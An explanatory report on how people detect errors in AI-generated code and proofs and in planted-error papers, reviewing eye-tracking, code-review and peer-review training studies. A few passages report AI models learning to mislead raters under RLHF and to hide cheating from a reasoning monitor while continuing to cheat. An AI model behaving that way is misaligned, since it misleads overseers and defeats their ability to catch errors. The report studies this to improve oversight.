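*Human-Written vs. AI-Generated Code* (Cotroneo, Improta and Liguori, 2025) compared more than 500,000 samples of Python and Java written by people or by ChatGPT, DeepSeek-Coder and Qwen-Coder. The machine-written code was simpler and more repetitive. It was more likely to contain unused constructs and hard-coded debugging, and it had more high-risk security vulnerabilities. The human code was structurally more complex and had more problems that make a program hard to maintain.

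In this sample, code that looked simple was more likely than complicated code to contain a serious security hole. Programmers often assume the opposite when deciding where to look for errors, which is sensible for code written by people.

*Bugs in Large Language Models Generated Code* (Tambon, Moradi Dakhel et al., 2024) sorts 333 bugs from three earlier models, CodeGen, PanGu-Coder and Codex, into ten patterns. Several are familiar from beginners' work, such as syntax errors and missing corner cases (unusual inputs that the program doesn't handle). Stranger ones include calling a function that doesn't exist, stopping before the program is finished, and tailoring the code so closely to an example in the prompt that it fails on other inputs.

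A call to a function that doesn't exist usually crashes the program as soon as it is reached, so an agent that runs its own code can find and fix the mistake before a person sees it. Code that works only for the example in the prompt can pass a test based on that example. As systems do more of their own testing, the first kind of bug will probably make up a smaller share of the defects that reach reviewers, and the second kind a larger share. These studies can't confirm that, because the models they examined all predate the coding agents of 2026.

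### What training on approval rewards

Training a model on people's ratings can unintentionally make its remaining errors harder to notice. Suppose a model gives 100 answers, of which 70 are correct, 20 contain errors that raters notice and 10 contain errors that they miss. The raters approve 80 answers. If training makes the model produce only answers like those 80, in the same proportions, its error rate falls from 30% to 12.5%, but the raters go from noticing two thirds of its errors to noticing none.

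*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) reports that reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the standard way of training on ratings, made a model's answers convince people more often without making them correct more often. People had between three and ten minutes per item to judge the model's answers to questions about long texts and its solutions to programming problems, from before and after the training. The share of wrong answers they accepted rose by about 24 percentage points on the reading questions and 18 on the programming problems.

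After training, the models wrote less readable programs with fewer of the common errors that reviewers look for. Their incorrect programs also passed the evaluators' own tests more often. The models were small and the evaluators had little time, so the figures are a poor guide to what an expert with more time would miss in a modern system's work.

Later research found similar pressure when the checker is an automatic monitor. Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, studied a model that had learned to cheat on coding tasks and often said so in its written reasoning. When they penalised it for reasoning that revealed the cheating, it eventually learned to leave out the intention but kept cheating. This matters because developers increasingly train models with automatic graders, which also miss some errors.

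Training can also make a model's errors easier to find. In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) rewarded a model for solving school mathematics problems in a way that a weaker model could check. As training went on, people with limited time also became more accurate at judging its solutions, but less accurate at judging those from a version trained to convince the weaker model of wrong answers. How easy a model's errors are to find therefore depends partly on its developer's choices, and could differ a great deal between two equally capable models.

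### New models, new mistakes

A teacher who wants to show people typical machine errors needs examples, and these date quickly. First Proof's *Third Batch Benchmark* (2026) reports that ProofCouncil solved nine of the ten problems and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved seven, each two more than in the second batch four months earlier. Together, the five systems listed solved all ten. About thirty referees graded the answers blind, scoring correctness, exposition and attribution separately.

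Some of the old signs of error had become less useful. Leading models cited the literature much better than before, although the referees considered the citations adequate in only four of Astra's ten solutions and seven of ProofCouncil's. The writing had improved less. A third of ProofCouncil's answers received negative scores for exposition, even though nearly all were correct, so a checker who still treated awkward writing as a warning would mostly have flagged sound proofs.

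Models now make very few errors on easier material. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *AI has its own style in mathematical proving*, had models prove all 465 propositions of Euclid's *Elements*. Claude Opus 4.6 attempted the full set three times and got between 1.5% and 2.2% wrong each time. The errors fell mostly on harder propositions, but the model proved every proposition correctly in at least one run. A student who memorised which propositions it got wrong would therefore have learned little about where it would fail next. The study's AI judge found no errors in the proofs by two newer models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra.

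Formal checking changes where people need to look for errors in a proof. In October 2026 OpenAI released solutions to hundreds of open mathematical problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that 42% came with a complete proof in Lean, a language in which a computer can verify every step. For those, people no longer need to look for a faulty step, but they still need to confirm that the Lean statement matches the original problem. Four days after the release, nobody had done so. Checking the statement is a different task from finding a gap in the reasoning, and practice at one may not prepare people for the other. Across the whole release, OpenAI had by then withdrawn three proofs and repaired fourteen, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for work at the frontier.

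Older kinds of mistake also still appear. The third batch included a system built on Kimi K3, an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. All its solutions contained major errors, and the referees judged it generally less capable than the leading model of December 2025. A mathematician in late 2026 might therefore receive one proof whose only flaw is an unmet condition on page 17, and another, just as neatly typeset, full of the mistakes that the best systems made a year earlier.

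## What do expert checkers do that novices do not?

When neither the tone nor the layout of a proof shows where it is weak, readers have to check the reasoning. Research mathematicians do this much better than students. A course might be able to teach whatever part of their advantage comes from habits, such as where they look and what they ask, but a short course won't be enough if the advantage comes mostly from knowing a lot of mathematics.

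### Six proofs, two groups of readers

Inglis and Alcock (2012), in *Expert and Novice Approaches to Reading Mathematical Proofs*, recorded the eye movements of 18 first-year undergraduates and 12 research mathematicians at Loughborough University as they read six short proofs. The researchers presented four as students' attempts to prove that if n² is divisible by 3, then so is n, and the other two as submissions to a popular mathematics journal. Participants read each proof alone on a screen, with no time limit, and then marked it valid or invalid.

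Three of the proofs contain a clear mistake, and the other three are open to argument.

| Proof | Mathematicians who rejected it (of 12) | Students who rejected it (of 18) |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Uses one letter for two different numbers (clear mistake) | 12 | 9 |
| 4. Assumes what it sets out to prove (clear mistake) | 12 | 7 |
| 6. Relies on a false claim about primes (clear mistake) | 12 | 10 |
| 2. Awkwardly worded proof by contradiction | 5 | 7 |
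| 3. Leaves out the reason for its main step | 7 | 14 |
| 5. Finds the integral of 1/x as a limit | 6 | 7 |

Every mathematician rejected all three flawed proofs, while the students rejected them 48% of the time, about the rate expected from guessing. The mathematics in proof 2 works, and 42% of the mathematicians rejected it, compared with 39% of the students. If proof 2 counts as sound, the two groups had similar false-alarm rates but very different hit rates, so the mathematicians were better at distinguishing flawed proofs from sound ones (higher d′), not just more inclined to reject proofs. One proof is weak evidence for this, and Inglis and Alcock chose not to score any of the verdicts as right or wrong because the validity of some of the proofs is contestable.

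The mathematicians spent 45% of their reading time on formulae, compared with 55% for the students. Each group spent about six minutes in total on the formulae, but the mathematicians spent longer on the words, though their overall reading time wasn't significantly longer. Words such as "suppose", "since" and "thus" express much of a proof's logic. The mathematicians also moved their eyes from one line to another about 79 times per proof, compared with 53 for the students. Most of these extra movements were back and forth between neighbouring lines.

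### Checking a single inference

Inglis and Alcock think the mathematicians were looking for the reasons that connect one line to the next. Authors leave many of these out, because a proof that stated them all would be impractically long. To check an inference, a reader has to

1. notice that the new line needs a justification;
2. infer the justification that the author had in mind;
3. evaluate whether it is true and applies here.

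Proof 3, for example, goes from n × n = 3x to "3 divides n". The reader has to notice the jump, identify the missing rule about primes dividing a product, and confirm that 3 is prime. The same step fails in the earlier proof about divisibility by 6.

Proof 6 is a supposed proof that infinitely many primes leave remainder 1 when divided by 4. Its claim, halfway through, that every number with remainder 1 has a prime factor with remainder 1 is false for 9, whose only prime factor is 3. Inglis and Alcock classified six of the eight moves from one line to the next as needing a justification, and counted how often readers looked back from a line to the previous one and then returned. The mathematicians did this about 15 more times where a justification was needed than where it wasn't, compared with 5 more times for the students. These appear to be total counts. If so, the mathematicians' larger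 gap may not mean they were more selective about where they looked back, because anyone who looked back more often everywhere would also show a larger gap.

The students, too, looked back more where a justification was needed. They may have noticed the gaps but put less effort into filling them. Their verdicts fit this explanation, since they rejected proof 3, whose main weakness is a missing reason, more often than any other proof. Eye movements can't confirm or rule it out, because they show where people looked but not whether they understood what they saw.

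Even experts don't work through all three steps for every line. Weber (2008), in *How do mathematicians determine if an argument is a valid proof?*, had eight mathematicians think aloud while judging arguments in number theory. Between them, they read 225 assertions that they could reasonably have questioned, and they accepted 122 of these at once without comment. They hesitated over another 77 before finding a reason to accept them. They constructed a proper proof of the step in 15 of those cases, found an informal argument in 33, and relied on numerical examples in 19, including two where they used only one example.

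Trying examples can quickly expose a false claim, but it provides only weak evidence that a claim is true. A reader who tested the claim in proof 6 on 5, 13 and 17 would see it hold every time, but all eight of Weber's mathematicians rejected a nearly identical version of that proof. They also chose their examples deliberately. One, checking a claim about powers of 2, tried some powers of 2, then odd numbers, then even numbers that weren't powers of 2.

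### Reading for structure

A reader who checks each line against the one before can still miss a fault in the overall plan. In a proof that treats several cases separately, for instance, every line may be correct while one case is missing. *Why and how mathematicians read proofs* (Weber and Mejía-Ramos, 2011) distinguishes line-by-line reading from modular reading, in which the reader divides the proof into a few main parts and checks whether together they establish the theorem. The third strategy it describes is to rely on other mathematicians who have already read the proof, which doesn't help with a newly generated proof that no one else has read.

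Seven of the eight mathematicians in Weber's study started with an argument's structure. One saw that an argument began by assuming n² was odd, and looked ahead to check that it also covered the even case. Another rejected an argument on reading its second line, which assumed the conclusion.

In one survey, 92% of mathematicians agreed that they often skim a proof for its main ideas before reading it line by line. However, Inglis and Alcock found no sign of this in their 2012 eye-movement recordings. On average, the mathematicians they recorded had used half their reading time before they first looked at the last line. One mathematician said afterwards that she typically scanned a proof first, but her eye movements didn't match her description.

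Critics replied that such short proofs don't need skimming. So for *Watching Mathematicians Read Mathematics*, Inglis and Alcock (2018) recorded ten mathematicians as each read a research paper they had been planning to read. The papers were 4 to 53 pages long, and the sessions lasted 17 to 65 minutes. Inglis and Alcock counted a reading as a skim if the person's attention reached the last third of the paper within the first third of the time. None of the ten skimmed by this measure. Five read more or less straight through, three went back to reread some sections, and two fitted neither pattern.

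Mathematicians may use "skim" to describe a whole session like this, and check the details on another day. The ten were also reading to write a short review of the paper's main results, not to look for errors. Still, the mismatch is a reason to be careful about basing a course on how experts say they read, since they may describe something they don't do. Looking ahead for a missing case is a better candidate for teaching than skimming, because Weber watched a mathematician do it.

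### Where experts disagree

Weber's mathematicians also judged proof 3, the one with the missing reason. Two accepted it, five rejected it and one couldn't decide. All eight knew the rule about primes that would fill the gap, but they weren't sure whether a student on an introductory course could use it without proving it first.

Inglis, Mejia-Ramos and colleagues (2013), in *On mathematicians' different standards when evaluating elementary proofs*, asked 109 mathematicians to judge one purported proof in undergraduate calculus. The mathematicians disagreed substantially, and applied mathematicians were more likely than pure mathematicians to accept the proof. Those who accepted it usually still did after seeing a reason others had given for rejecting it. Carelessness therefore doesn't explain most of the disagreement, since people who had merely overlooked a fatal flaw would probably have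 changed their minds when shown it.

Weber and Czocher (2019), in *On mathematicians' disagreements on what constitutes a proof*, found more agreement when they showed 94 mathematicians five arguments. There was a strong consensus that the typical proofs, which used standard methods, were valid. The mathematicians split over a visual argument and a computer-assisted one, and many expected colleagues to judge these differently.

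These disputes are about how much a proof may leave out and which methods it may use. All 20 mathematicians in the 2008 and 2012 studies rejected the clearly flawed proofs, so the disputes don't suggest that experts have trouble recognising a plainly false step. But they make false alarms harder to count. If a test treats proof 3 as sound, a reader who objects to it is marked as raising a false alarm, even though five of Weber's eight mathematicians would defend the objection. Testers can reduce this problem by telling readers which results a proof may use without justification.

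### Who is supposed to have written it?

Mathematicians' standards also depend on whose work they think they are reading. Davies, Miller and Infante (2021), in *The role of authorial context in mathematicians’ evaluations of proof*, interviewed nine mathematicians at a university in the eastern United States about three short proofs with a few details left out. The interviewers first said that a colleague had presented the proofs in a lecture, then showed the same proofs again as a student's work. Most of the mathematicians accepted the proofs from the colleague but were more critical of them when they came from the student. One said she had assumed that the colleague's version would be "correct and good".

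Some of this is reasonable, because a lecturer may leave a gap for the class to fill, whereas a student has to show that they can fill it. Everyone also saw the colleague's version first, so the harsher verdicts came from a second reading. More importantly, the proofs contained omissions but no mistakes, so the experiment can't show that a trusted author's name makes people miss errors.

Weber's interviews suggest how knowing who wrote a proof might affect the way mathematicians check it. Four of the eight mathematicians he interviewed said they would be more inclined to assume a doubtful step was wrong if a student had written it. They would work harder to find a justification for such a step in a colleague's proof. One explained that if he gave every student the same benefit of the doubt, he would never finish grading.

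Reading a language model's proof as if a colleague or a student had written it carries risks. A checker who trusts the proof like a colleague's may assume that any gap can be filled and move on, but the models in First Proof's second batch tended to gloss over the hardest steps. A checker used to grading students may dismiss a strange step as nonsense and so reject a correct proof, such as the badly written topology solution from that batch.

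It seems better to combine the two, by working as hard to understand a strange step as if a colleague had written it, but accepting a missing step only after finding the reason for it. This is an inference, because the mathematicians in these studies thought they were judging human work. A label saying that a machine wrote the proof might make readers more suspicious or more trusting. Either way, the label would probably shift their criterion for calling a step wrong, and there is no reason to think it would improve their sensitivity to errors.

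### How programmers read code under review

Programmers seem to look over the whole program first, at least when it is short. In *Analyzing Individual Performance of Source Code Review Using Reviewers' Eye Movement*, Uwano, Nakamura and colleagues (2006) gave five graduate students six C programs of 12 to 23 lines. The students knew each program contained exactly one logical defect, such as a loop that stopped one step too early, and they had five minutes to find it. On average, they looked at 73% of the lines in the first 30% of the review time, then concentrated on particular parts.

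Students who rushed this first scan tended to take longer to find the defect. When the scan took less than 80% of the average time, they took up to two and a half times as long as average to find the defect, but after longer scans they found it faster than average. Uwano and colleagues suggest that a careful scan helps a reviewer identify suspicious lines, and that rushing it leaves the reviewer stuck on irrelevant ones. But this is a correlation from 27 usable recordings of five people, and a more careful student might both scan longer and find defects sooner. Sharif and colleagues also observed an opening scan in a 2012 eye-tracking study.

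The students in Uwano's study had all been programming for three or four years, so the study can't show how experts differ from novices. *An analysis of implicit knowledge in software review*, a summary of follow-up research in Japan's KAKEN grants database, reports that good and bad reviewers moved their eyes differently. It also suggests that design documents and code call for different ways of reading. If so, there may be no single pattern of eye movements worth teaching to everyone who checks technical work.

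Changes to real software are often far too long to scan in a few seconds. In *Code Review Comprehension*, Wurzel Gonçalves, Rani and colleagues (2025) watched ten experienced reviewers carry out 25 reviews from their own work queues. The changes ranged from 2 lines to more than 34,000, though one automatically generated file made up most of the largest change. The reviewers thought aloud and then answered questions about what they had done.

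In 23 of the 25 reviews, the reviewers started by finding out what the code change was for, usually from its title, description and linked discussions. They generally read small changes from top to bottom. For larger ones, some dealt with the easy files first so they could concentrate on the rest. Others started with the core of the change and followed its effects through the program, or reviewed the change in chunks. Two reviewers who worked in chunks finished by reading the whole change in order, because reviewing the parts separately can hide inconsistencies between them.

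The reviewers also compared the code with a solution they already had in mind. One read the title of a change that added a counter and, before opening the files, predicted how the author would have implemented it. This can help a reviewer notice something missing, which is hard to do by looking only at what is there. But reviewers may give little further attention to code that looks roughly as they expected. One said of a change, "This is pretty much what I expected to see", and approved it. People miss the error in the Moses question for a similar reason.

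Experienced reviewers don't always aim for full understanding. They sometimes reviewed only part of a change or left the details to a colleague. One said he trusted the automated tests when a change was very big, so the largest changes may get the shallowest reviews. These shortcuts make sense if the author is a careful colleague, but they are riskier with AI-written code, which may work only for the example in the prompt.

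Wurzel Gonçalves and colleagues recruited most of their reviewers on other people's recommendations, observed no novices, and didn't measure how many defects the reviewers found or missed. Their study describes well how respected reviewers work, but it can't show which of these strategies catch more errors, or whether experience helps reviewers catch more. Answering those questions requires experiments on code inspection.

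### Habits and knowledge

Several of these habits seem teachable. A course could teach people to read the connecting words as carefully as the formulae and to ask why each line follows. It could also teach them to check what an argument assumes and whether it covers every case, or to write down what a code change should contain before opening it. In proof 6, the students who accepted the false claim surely knew that 9 is 3 × 3, so some might have rejected it if they had tried a few more numbers. Self-explanation training, in which readers practise stating why each step follows, is meant to build this sort of habit.

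Inferring and evaluating a justification usually takes knowledge of the particular field or codebase. One of the mathematicians Weber studied worked in analysis, and described having "a big bag of examples and counterexamples" and a good sense of which arguments would work there. In number theory, this mathematician didn't trust their intuition and had to check every step logically. A reviewer in the 2025 study moved through changes quickly because she knew the project's code very well, but said that something completely new could take her an hour.

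A course could teach outsiders to check step by step, as the analyst did in number theory, but this would help only where they know enough to answer the questions they raise. In the First Proof solution that misused an "almost everywhere" theorem, a trained reader might ask whether the theorem covers every point, but would still need to know what it says and why the exceptions matter for that problem. Weber concludes that introductory courses may be able to teach basic checks, such as whether an argument has a legitimate structure, but that students have to learn other strategies while studying each new area of mathematics. This is a reason to expect only limited far transfer, for example from proofs to code.

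Comparing experts with novices also can't show that teaching an expert habit will help. The mathematicians in the 2012 study differed from the students in age, years of study and success in a competitive profession. Their frequent looking back may have helped them judge the proofs, or it may have been a by-product of knowing what to look for, in which case students who copied the eye movements would gain nothing. Some of the mathematicians may have already read this way when they were 18. The ten who read research papers didn't all read in the same way, so it isn't obvious which expert a novice should copy.

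Mathematics teachers have had trouble turning expert habits into lessons. Weber recounts that they once tried to improve students' problem solving by describing mathematicians' strategies and having students practise them. This did not work, and students made substantial gains only after researchers had analysed the strategies in depth and designed the instruction carefully. Only training experiments can show whether the same is true of checking proofs or code.

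## Can reviewers of scientific papers be trained to find planted errors?

Some of the best training experiments took place at medical journals. An editor can test how well reviewers check papers by sending them one with planted errors and seeing which errors they report.

In 1998 William Baxt and colleagues reported sending reviewers for *Annals of Emergency Medicine* a made-up account of a drug trial with 10 major and 13 minor errors planted in it. The 203 who replied missed about two thirds of the major errors, and 68% did not realise that the results did not support the conclusions. In the same year, Fiona Godlee and colleagues described a similar experiment at the *BMJ*. It mainly tested whether it mattered if reviewers knew the authors' names or had to sign their reports (Bruce, Chauvin and colleagues, 2016, *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review*). Reviewers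 found an average of two of the paper's eight planted errors.

Trisha Greenhalgh, a professor of primary care, reviewed a planted-error paper for the *BMJ*, apparently this one, and later objected to how the journal scored reviewers. In letters to *Times Higher Education* by Greenhalgh and Wells, she recalls telling the journal that the paper would probably never be publishable. She listed three fatal flaws and offered to look for more, but the journal never asked her to. Reviewers can therefore list fewer errors than they could have found.

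Early stopping doesn't explain all the misses, though. In Baxt's experiment, reviewers who recommended accepting the paper found only 17% of the major errors, compared with 39% for those who recommended rejecting it. Those who recommended acceptance can't have stopped because they had already found enough errors to reject the paper.

Stopping early is also a bigger problem when a machine wrote the paper and will revise it. Three fatal flaws are enough for an editor to reject a manuscript. But if someone sends three objections back to a language model, it may fix those and return a draft that still contains the other five errors.

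### The *BMJ* trial

Schroter, Black and colleagues (2004), in *Effects of training on quality of peer review*, tested whether training could improve these numbers. They randomly assigned 607 of the *BMJ*'s reviewers (609 according to the first report) to a one-day workshop, a self-taught package or no training. About half of the reviewers they considered had agreed to take part.

The researchers used three published papers, each reporting a randomised trial of a way to organise clinical work, a subject that most medical reviewers could follow. They removed the authors' names, changed the titles and added nine major and five minor errors to each paper. Every reviewer assessed the first paper before any training. They received the second paper two to three months after the training, and the third about six months after that. The reviewers knew that the papers were part of a study.

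The workshop and the package both taught what the journal's editors want from a review and how to appraise a randomised trial critically, and both included practical exercises. Two researchers then counted the major errors each review had identified, without knowing the reviewer's group, and their counts agreed closely.

Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008), in *What errors do peer reviewers detect*, report that the three groups performed about equally at the start, finding an average of 2.58 major errors in the first paper. The table shows the results after training.

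| Group | Major errors found in second paper (of 9) | Major errors found in third paper (of 9) | Recommended rejecting second paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-taught package | 3.14 | 3.37 | 92% |
| Workshop | 2.96 | 3.18 | 84% |
| No training | 2.13 | 2.71 | 76% |

On the second paper, the trained reviewers found on average nearly one more major error than the untrained ones, an increase of 40 to 50%, but they still missed about two thirds of the errors. Their reviews took no longer. A training package that reviewers worked through at home was at least as effective as a full day of teaching, which matters to a journal with thousands of volunteer reviewers.

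Editors also rated each review on a five-point quality scale. The package group's reviews of the second paper scored 2.85, and the untrained group's scored 2.56. Before the trial, Schroter and colleagues decided that a difference smaller than 0.4 would not matter to an editor, so they concluded that short training had only a slight impact and did not recommend it. The BMJ (2004) offered the training to its other reviewers anyway, and planned to revise the materials after further evaluation.

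### Did the gain fade?

The trained reviewers in this trial found slightly more errors in the third paper than in the second, although later writers often cite the trial as evidence that the benefit of training disappears within months. The gap between trained and untrained reviewers narrowed because the untrained reviewers improved faster. It was still 0.66 errors for the package and 0.47 for the workshop, but neither difference was statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for scores on the first paper and for multiple comparisons. Schroter and colleagues concluded that the benefit was no longer apparent on the third paper.

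A later review gives a more favourable result. Cochrane's *What are the benefits of training peer reviewers?* (2023) covers ten randomised trials, but its result for error detection comes from just one, with 418 reviewers. Trained reviewers found an average of 3.25 of nine errors and untrained ones 2.7, a difference of 0.55 (95% confidence interval 0.20 to 0.90). These figures match those for the third paper of the *BMJ* trial if the two trained groups are combined, so they apparently come from the same data. If so, the effect that seemed to have vanished was still there, but was too small to detect without combining the groups. Cochrane has low certainty in this result and concludes overall that training may lead to little or no improvement in peer review.

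It isn't clear why the untrained reviewers caught up. Reviewing two faulty papers may have taught them some of what the others had learned from the course. Drop-out could also have contributed, because the reviewers who left after the first paper had found fewer errors in it than those who stayed (2.11 versus 2.67). Schroter and colleagues suspect that some people who never used the package also didn't return the second review. That would have left the more diligent people in the package group and made the package look better than it was.

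The trial is therefore evidence of a modest gain a few months after a short course. After more than six months, the gain may be half an error. The trial can't show how quickly any one reviewer forgets, because the three papers contained different errors and may not have been equally hard.

### What the reviewers caught

In all three papers, reviewers noticed biased randomisation more often than any other error. A randomised trial has to assign treatments by chance, because otherwise the groups may differ from the start. In each paper, more than 60% of the reviewers who recommended rejection identified this error, compared with fewer than 40% of the other reviewers.

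Biased randomisation is a well-known flaw, and reviewers know where in a paper to look for it. If more than a third of a journal's reviewers can miss it, even more will probably miss a less familiar error. Schroter and colleagues warn editors not to rely on reviewers to detect errors, particularly those concerning a study's context. Finding these presumably requires knowledge of earlier research that the paper itself doesn't supply. Similarly, a reader has to know what a theorem requires to notice that it has been misapplied.

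Like the fluent errors of language models, these planted errors were surrounded by competent prose, because the papers had already been through peer review and publication. Reviewers therefore couldn't rely on clumsy writing to find them. In other ways the papers were unlike machine-generated work. Nine major errors in one paper is a lot, and Schroter and colleagues say that the *BMJ* would not usually send its reviewers anything so poor. We can learn little from the results about how often the same reviewers would catch a single bad step in an otherwise sound manuscript.

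### More skill or more suspicion?

All three papers were faulty, and the researchers counted the errors that reviewers found but not the unfounded objections they raised. The trial therefore has hit rates but no false-alarm rates.

Reviewers got credit for a planted error only if they named it, so a general distrust of the paper was not enough. But reviewers can notice something odd and decide not to mention it. After a day spent learning what editors want, they may mention more of these doubts, some of which will be right.

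A slightly greater readiness to object could explain the whole gain. On the second paper, the untrained reviewers found 24% of the major errors and the package group found 35%. Suppose the untrained reviewers also objected wrongly to 5% of the paper's sound features, and the package group to about 9%. The two groups would then have the same d′, and the package would have taught its users to object more readily without teaching them to tell good methods from bad. Nobody knows whether this happened, but the trial can't rule it out.

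The recommendations to reject give some support to this explanation. By the third paper, the difference in errors found had shrunk, but 91% of the package group still recommended rejection, compared with 74% of the untrained group. That gap was as large as before. The training may therefore have had a more lasting effect on reviewers' willingness to reject a paper than on their ability to find its errors. Or it may have taught them how serious the errors were. A reviewer who would have noticed biased randomisation without the course may have learned from it that this error can ruin a trial, which is a good reason to reject the paper. Because all three papers deserved rejection, the results cannot show whether the trained reviewers had become too harsh. Testing that would have required a sound paper.

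The number of errors reviewers find can also change without any teaching. EASE's *Positive-outcome bias in peer review* (2010) summarises an experiment by Emerson, Warme and colleagues in which 210 reviewers for two orthopaedic journals each read one of two versions of a paper, which differed only in whether the treatment had worked. Reviewers found more errors in the version that reported no difference between treatments, and they gave its methods lower scores, although the methods were identical in both versions. They probably looked harder, or were readier to complain, because they liked that version less.

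Something similar may have happened in the *BMJ* trial. Some reviewers searched for the papers online and found that they came from published articles. According to Schroter and colleagues, some of these reviewers assumed the work must be good, while others realised that somebody had added errors on purpose and looked harder for them.

### Feeling better trained

Most people who took the *BMJ*'s training and gave an opinion thought it would improve the quality of their reviews, including 81% of the workshop participants who answered and 82% of the package users who reviewed the second paper. The results do little to justify that optimism, since the average gain was about one error in nine and quality rose too little to matter to editors.

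*Mentored peer review of standardized manuscripts as a teaching tool for residents* (Wong, Strowd and colleagues, 2017) reports a trial with 78 trainee neurologists in the United States. The trainees all received the same five papers, one every two months, each with ten planted errors. Half of them had a mentor from the local faculty who was supposed to discuss each of the first four reviews with them. The other half had no mentor.

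At the end, the mentored residents were more likely than the others to agree that taking part had improved their understanding of research methods (an average of 3.69 on a five-point scale, compared with 2.61). They also felt better able to understand papers and apply the results to patients. But the two groups did not differ significantly in the quality of their final reviews (3.25 compared with 3.06) or in how much their scores changed on a test of statistics and epidemiology.

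Both groups did worse on the second knowledge test than on the first, with their combined average falling from 66% to 55%. The second test used different questions and may simply have been harder, but the scores show no sign of the learning that the mentored residents reported.

The trial is weak evidence that mentoring fails. Only 21 of the 78 residents reviewed all five papers, and the mentored residents who reported how often they met their mentors averaged 2.8 meetings instead of four. Wong and colleagues also judged the reviews on a general quality scale and did not make the number of planted errors found a main outcome, so a resident could have become better at finding errors without scoring much higher. The trial is better evidence about self-assessment, because having a mentor made residents feel they had learned more even though the tests detected no difference.

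This makes satisfaction surveys a poor way to evaluate a course, but it can be hard to do better. *A structured, journal-led peer-review mentoring program enhances peer review training* (Lyons-Warren, Aamodt and colleagues, 2024) followed 55 mentees who each took part in two mentored reviews between 2020 and 2023. It used several measures to compare the mentees before and after the programme, but had no untrained group. The untrained reviewers in the *BMJ* trial found more errors on their third paper than on their second, so improvement over time can occur without a course.

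### Feedback, mentors and experience

Michael Callaham and colleagues spent years trying to improve the reviewers at *Annals of Emergency Medicine*, where editors rate every review from 1 to 5. Their *Effect of attendance at a training session on peer reviewer quality* (1998) compared reviewers who chose to attend a four-hour workshop with similar reviewers who did not. The workshops were popular but didn't lead to better reviews.

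They then tested written feedback on reviewers whose ratings left room for improvement, and reported two randomised trials in *Effect of written feedback by editors on quality of reviews* (2002). Editors sent one group brief comments and the scores of their reviews. This did not improve later reviews either. However, the comparison group also received the other reviewers' reports and the editor's decision letter, from which an attentive reviewer could have learned which problems they had missed. The trials therefore tested only the effect of extra feedback.

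Houry, Green and Callaham (2012), in *Does mentoring new peer reviewers improve review quality?*, paired new reviewers with volunteers from among the journal's best. For the new reviewer's first three papers, both members of the pair reviewed the same manuscript and were supposed to discuss it. The 24 mentored reviewers averaged 3.5 on those papers, and the 22 reviewers without mentors averaged 3.4. With groups this small, the trial could have missed a benefit large enough to matter, up to about 0.6 points.

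Reviewing many papers does not seem to make people better at it. Ratings in both groups fell over time, and Houry and colleagues cite research showing that ratings across the journal's whole pool of reviewers fell by about 0.04 points a year. Over ten years that would add up to 0.4 points, a difference that the *BMJ* researchers had considered important on their own five-point scale.

One reason may be that reviewers rarely learn which errors they missed, whereas a chess player who overlooks a threat soon loses a piece. But the ratings measure how useful a review is to an editor, not the share of errors it finds. An experienced reviewer who writes a short report on the one flaw that matters could get a lower rating than a beginner who comments on everything.

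### Giving beginners a list of questions

The largest improvement came from a study that gave reviewers a narrow task and a tool. Chauvin, Ravaud and colleagues (2019), in *Accuracy in detecting inadequate research reporting by early career peer reviewers*, recruited 119 early-career researchers who had never reviewed a randomised trial. Each first completed an online module, where they practised on extracts from published trials and received an explanation after every attempt. They then spent up to half an hour checking one manuscript with the tool, COBPeer.

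The tool is based on CONSORT, a guideline that lists what a report of a randomised trial should contain. It breaks eight parts of the guideline into specific questions, such as whether the paper explains how the researchers generated the random sequence. Its ninth check is for a switched primary outcome, meaning the main result in the paper isn't the one the researchers registered in advance. The reviewer has to compare the paper with the trial register.

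Chauvin and colleagues compared the beginners' answers with the reports that the journals' usual reviewers had already written on the same manuscripts. Experienced systematic reviewers decided which answers were right. The beginners classified an average of 6.39 of the nine items correctly, compared with 5.03 for the usual review process. The table gives the underlying rates and the d′ values calculated from them.

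| What they were looking for | Who checked | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incomplete reporting | Beginners with COBPeer | 86% | 39% | 1.36 |
| Incomplete reporting | Usual peer review | 20% | 23% | −0.10 |
| Switched primary outcome | Beginners with COBPeer | 61% | 23% | 1.02 |
| Switched primary outcome | Usual peer review | 11% | 2% | 0.83 |

For incomplete reporting, the beginners objected far more often than the usual reviewers, but they were also much better at telling complete from incomplete reports. The usual reviewers' d′ was about zero, meaning they complained about as often when the information was present as when it was missing. But nobody had asked them to check these items, and the researchers counted silence as approval, so the result reflects less badly on them than it seems to.

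The beginners caught many more switched outcomes than the usual reviewers did, but mostly because they were more willing to object. They also raised many more false alarms, and the two groups' d′ values are close. These estimates are rough because the study included few switched outcomes.

Some of the false alarms on incomplete reporting arose because the tool's standard was stricter than the systematic reviewers'. The tool marked an item as incomplete if a single detail was missing, while the reviewers objected only when the omission would seriously hinder their own work, so a beginner who followed the tool perfectly could still raise a false alarm.

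The study doesn't show how much the module helped, because every beginner had both the module and the tool. The tool probably helped a lot, since each of its questions covered one small thing and beginners didn't have to notice for themselves that something was missing.

A list seems to help much less when reviewers only know about it. In two trials in the Cochrane review, journals emailed reviewers to remind them to check the items on a reporting checklist, which probably made little or no difference to how complete the papers were.

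COBPeer's questions are about missing information, which is easier to find than a false statement. A paper can fully describe a randomisation method that is biased. Language models can write every section that a guideline requires, so a machine-written manuscript might pass such a check even if its analysis is wrong. Comparing the paper with the trial register is more promising for AI-written work, because the reviewer has to consult a source outside the paper.

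### Was the training too short?

Defenders of training reply that a one-day course was unlikely to change how experienced researchers read. *What works for peer review and decision-making in research funding* (2022) takes the fading of the training's effect in the *BMJ* trial as a reason to try longer or repeated training. *Problems with Peer Review Shine a Light on Gaps in Scientific Training* (2023) proposes longer, more structured programmes in which reviewers practise on test manuscripts, so that teachers can see which problems they find.

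Schroter and colleagues describe no step in which reviewers learned which of the nine errors in the first paper they had missed, although that would have been the most specific feedback available. Houry and colleagues also point to feedback in explaining their own failure. They think reviewers need detailed comments soon after writing a review and a quick chance to try again, but most journals can provide neither.

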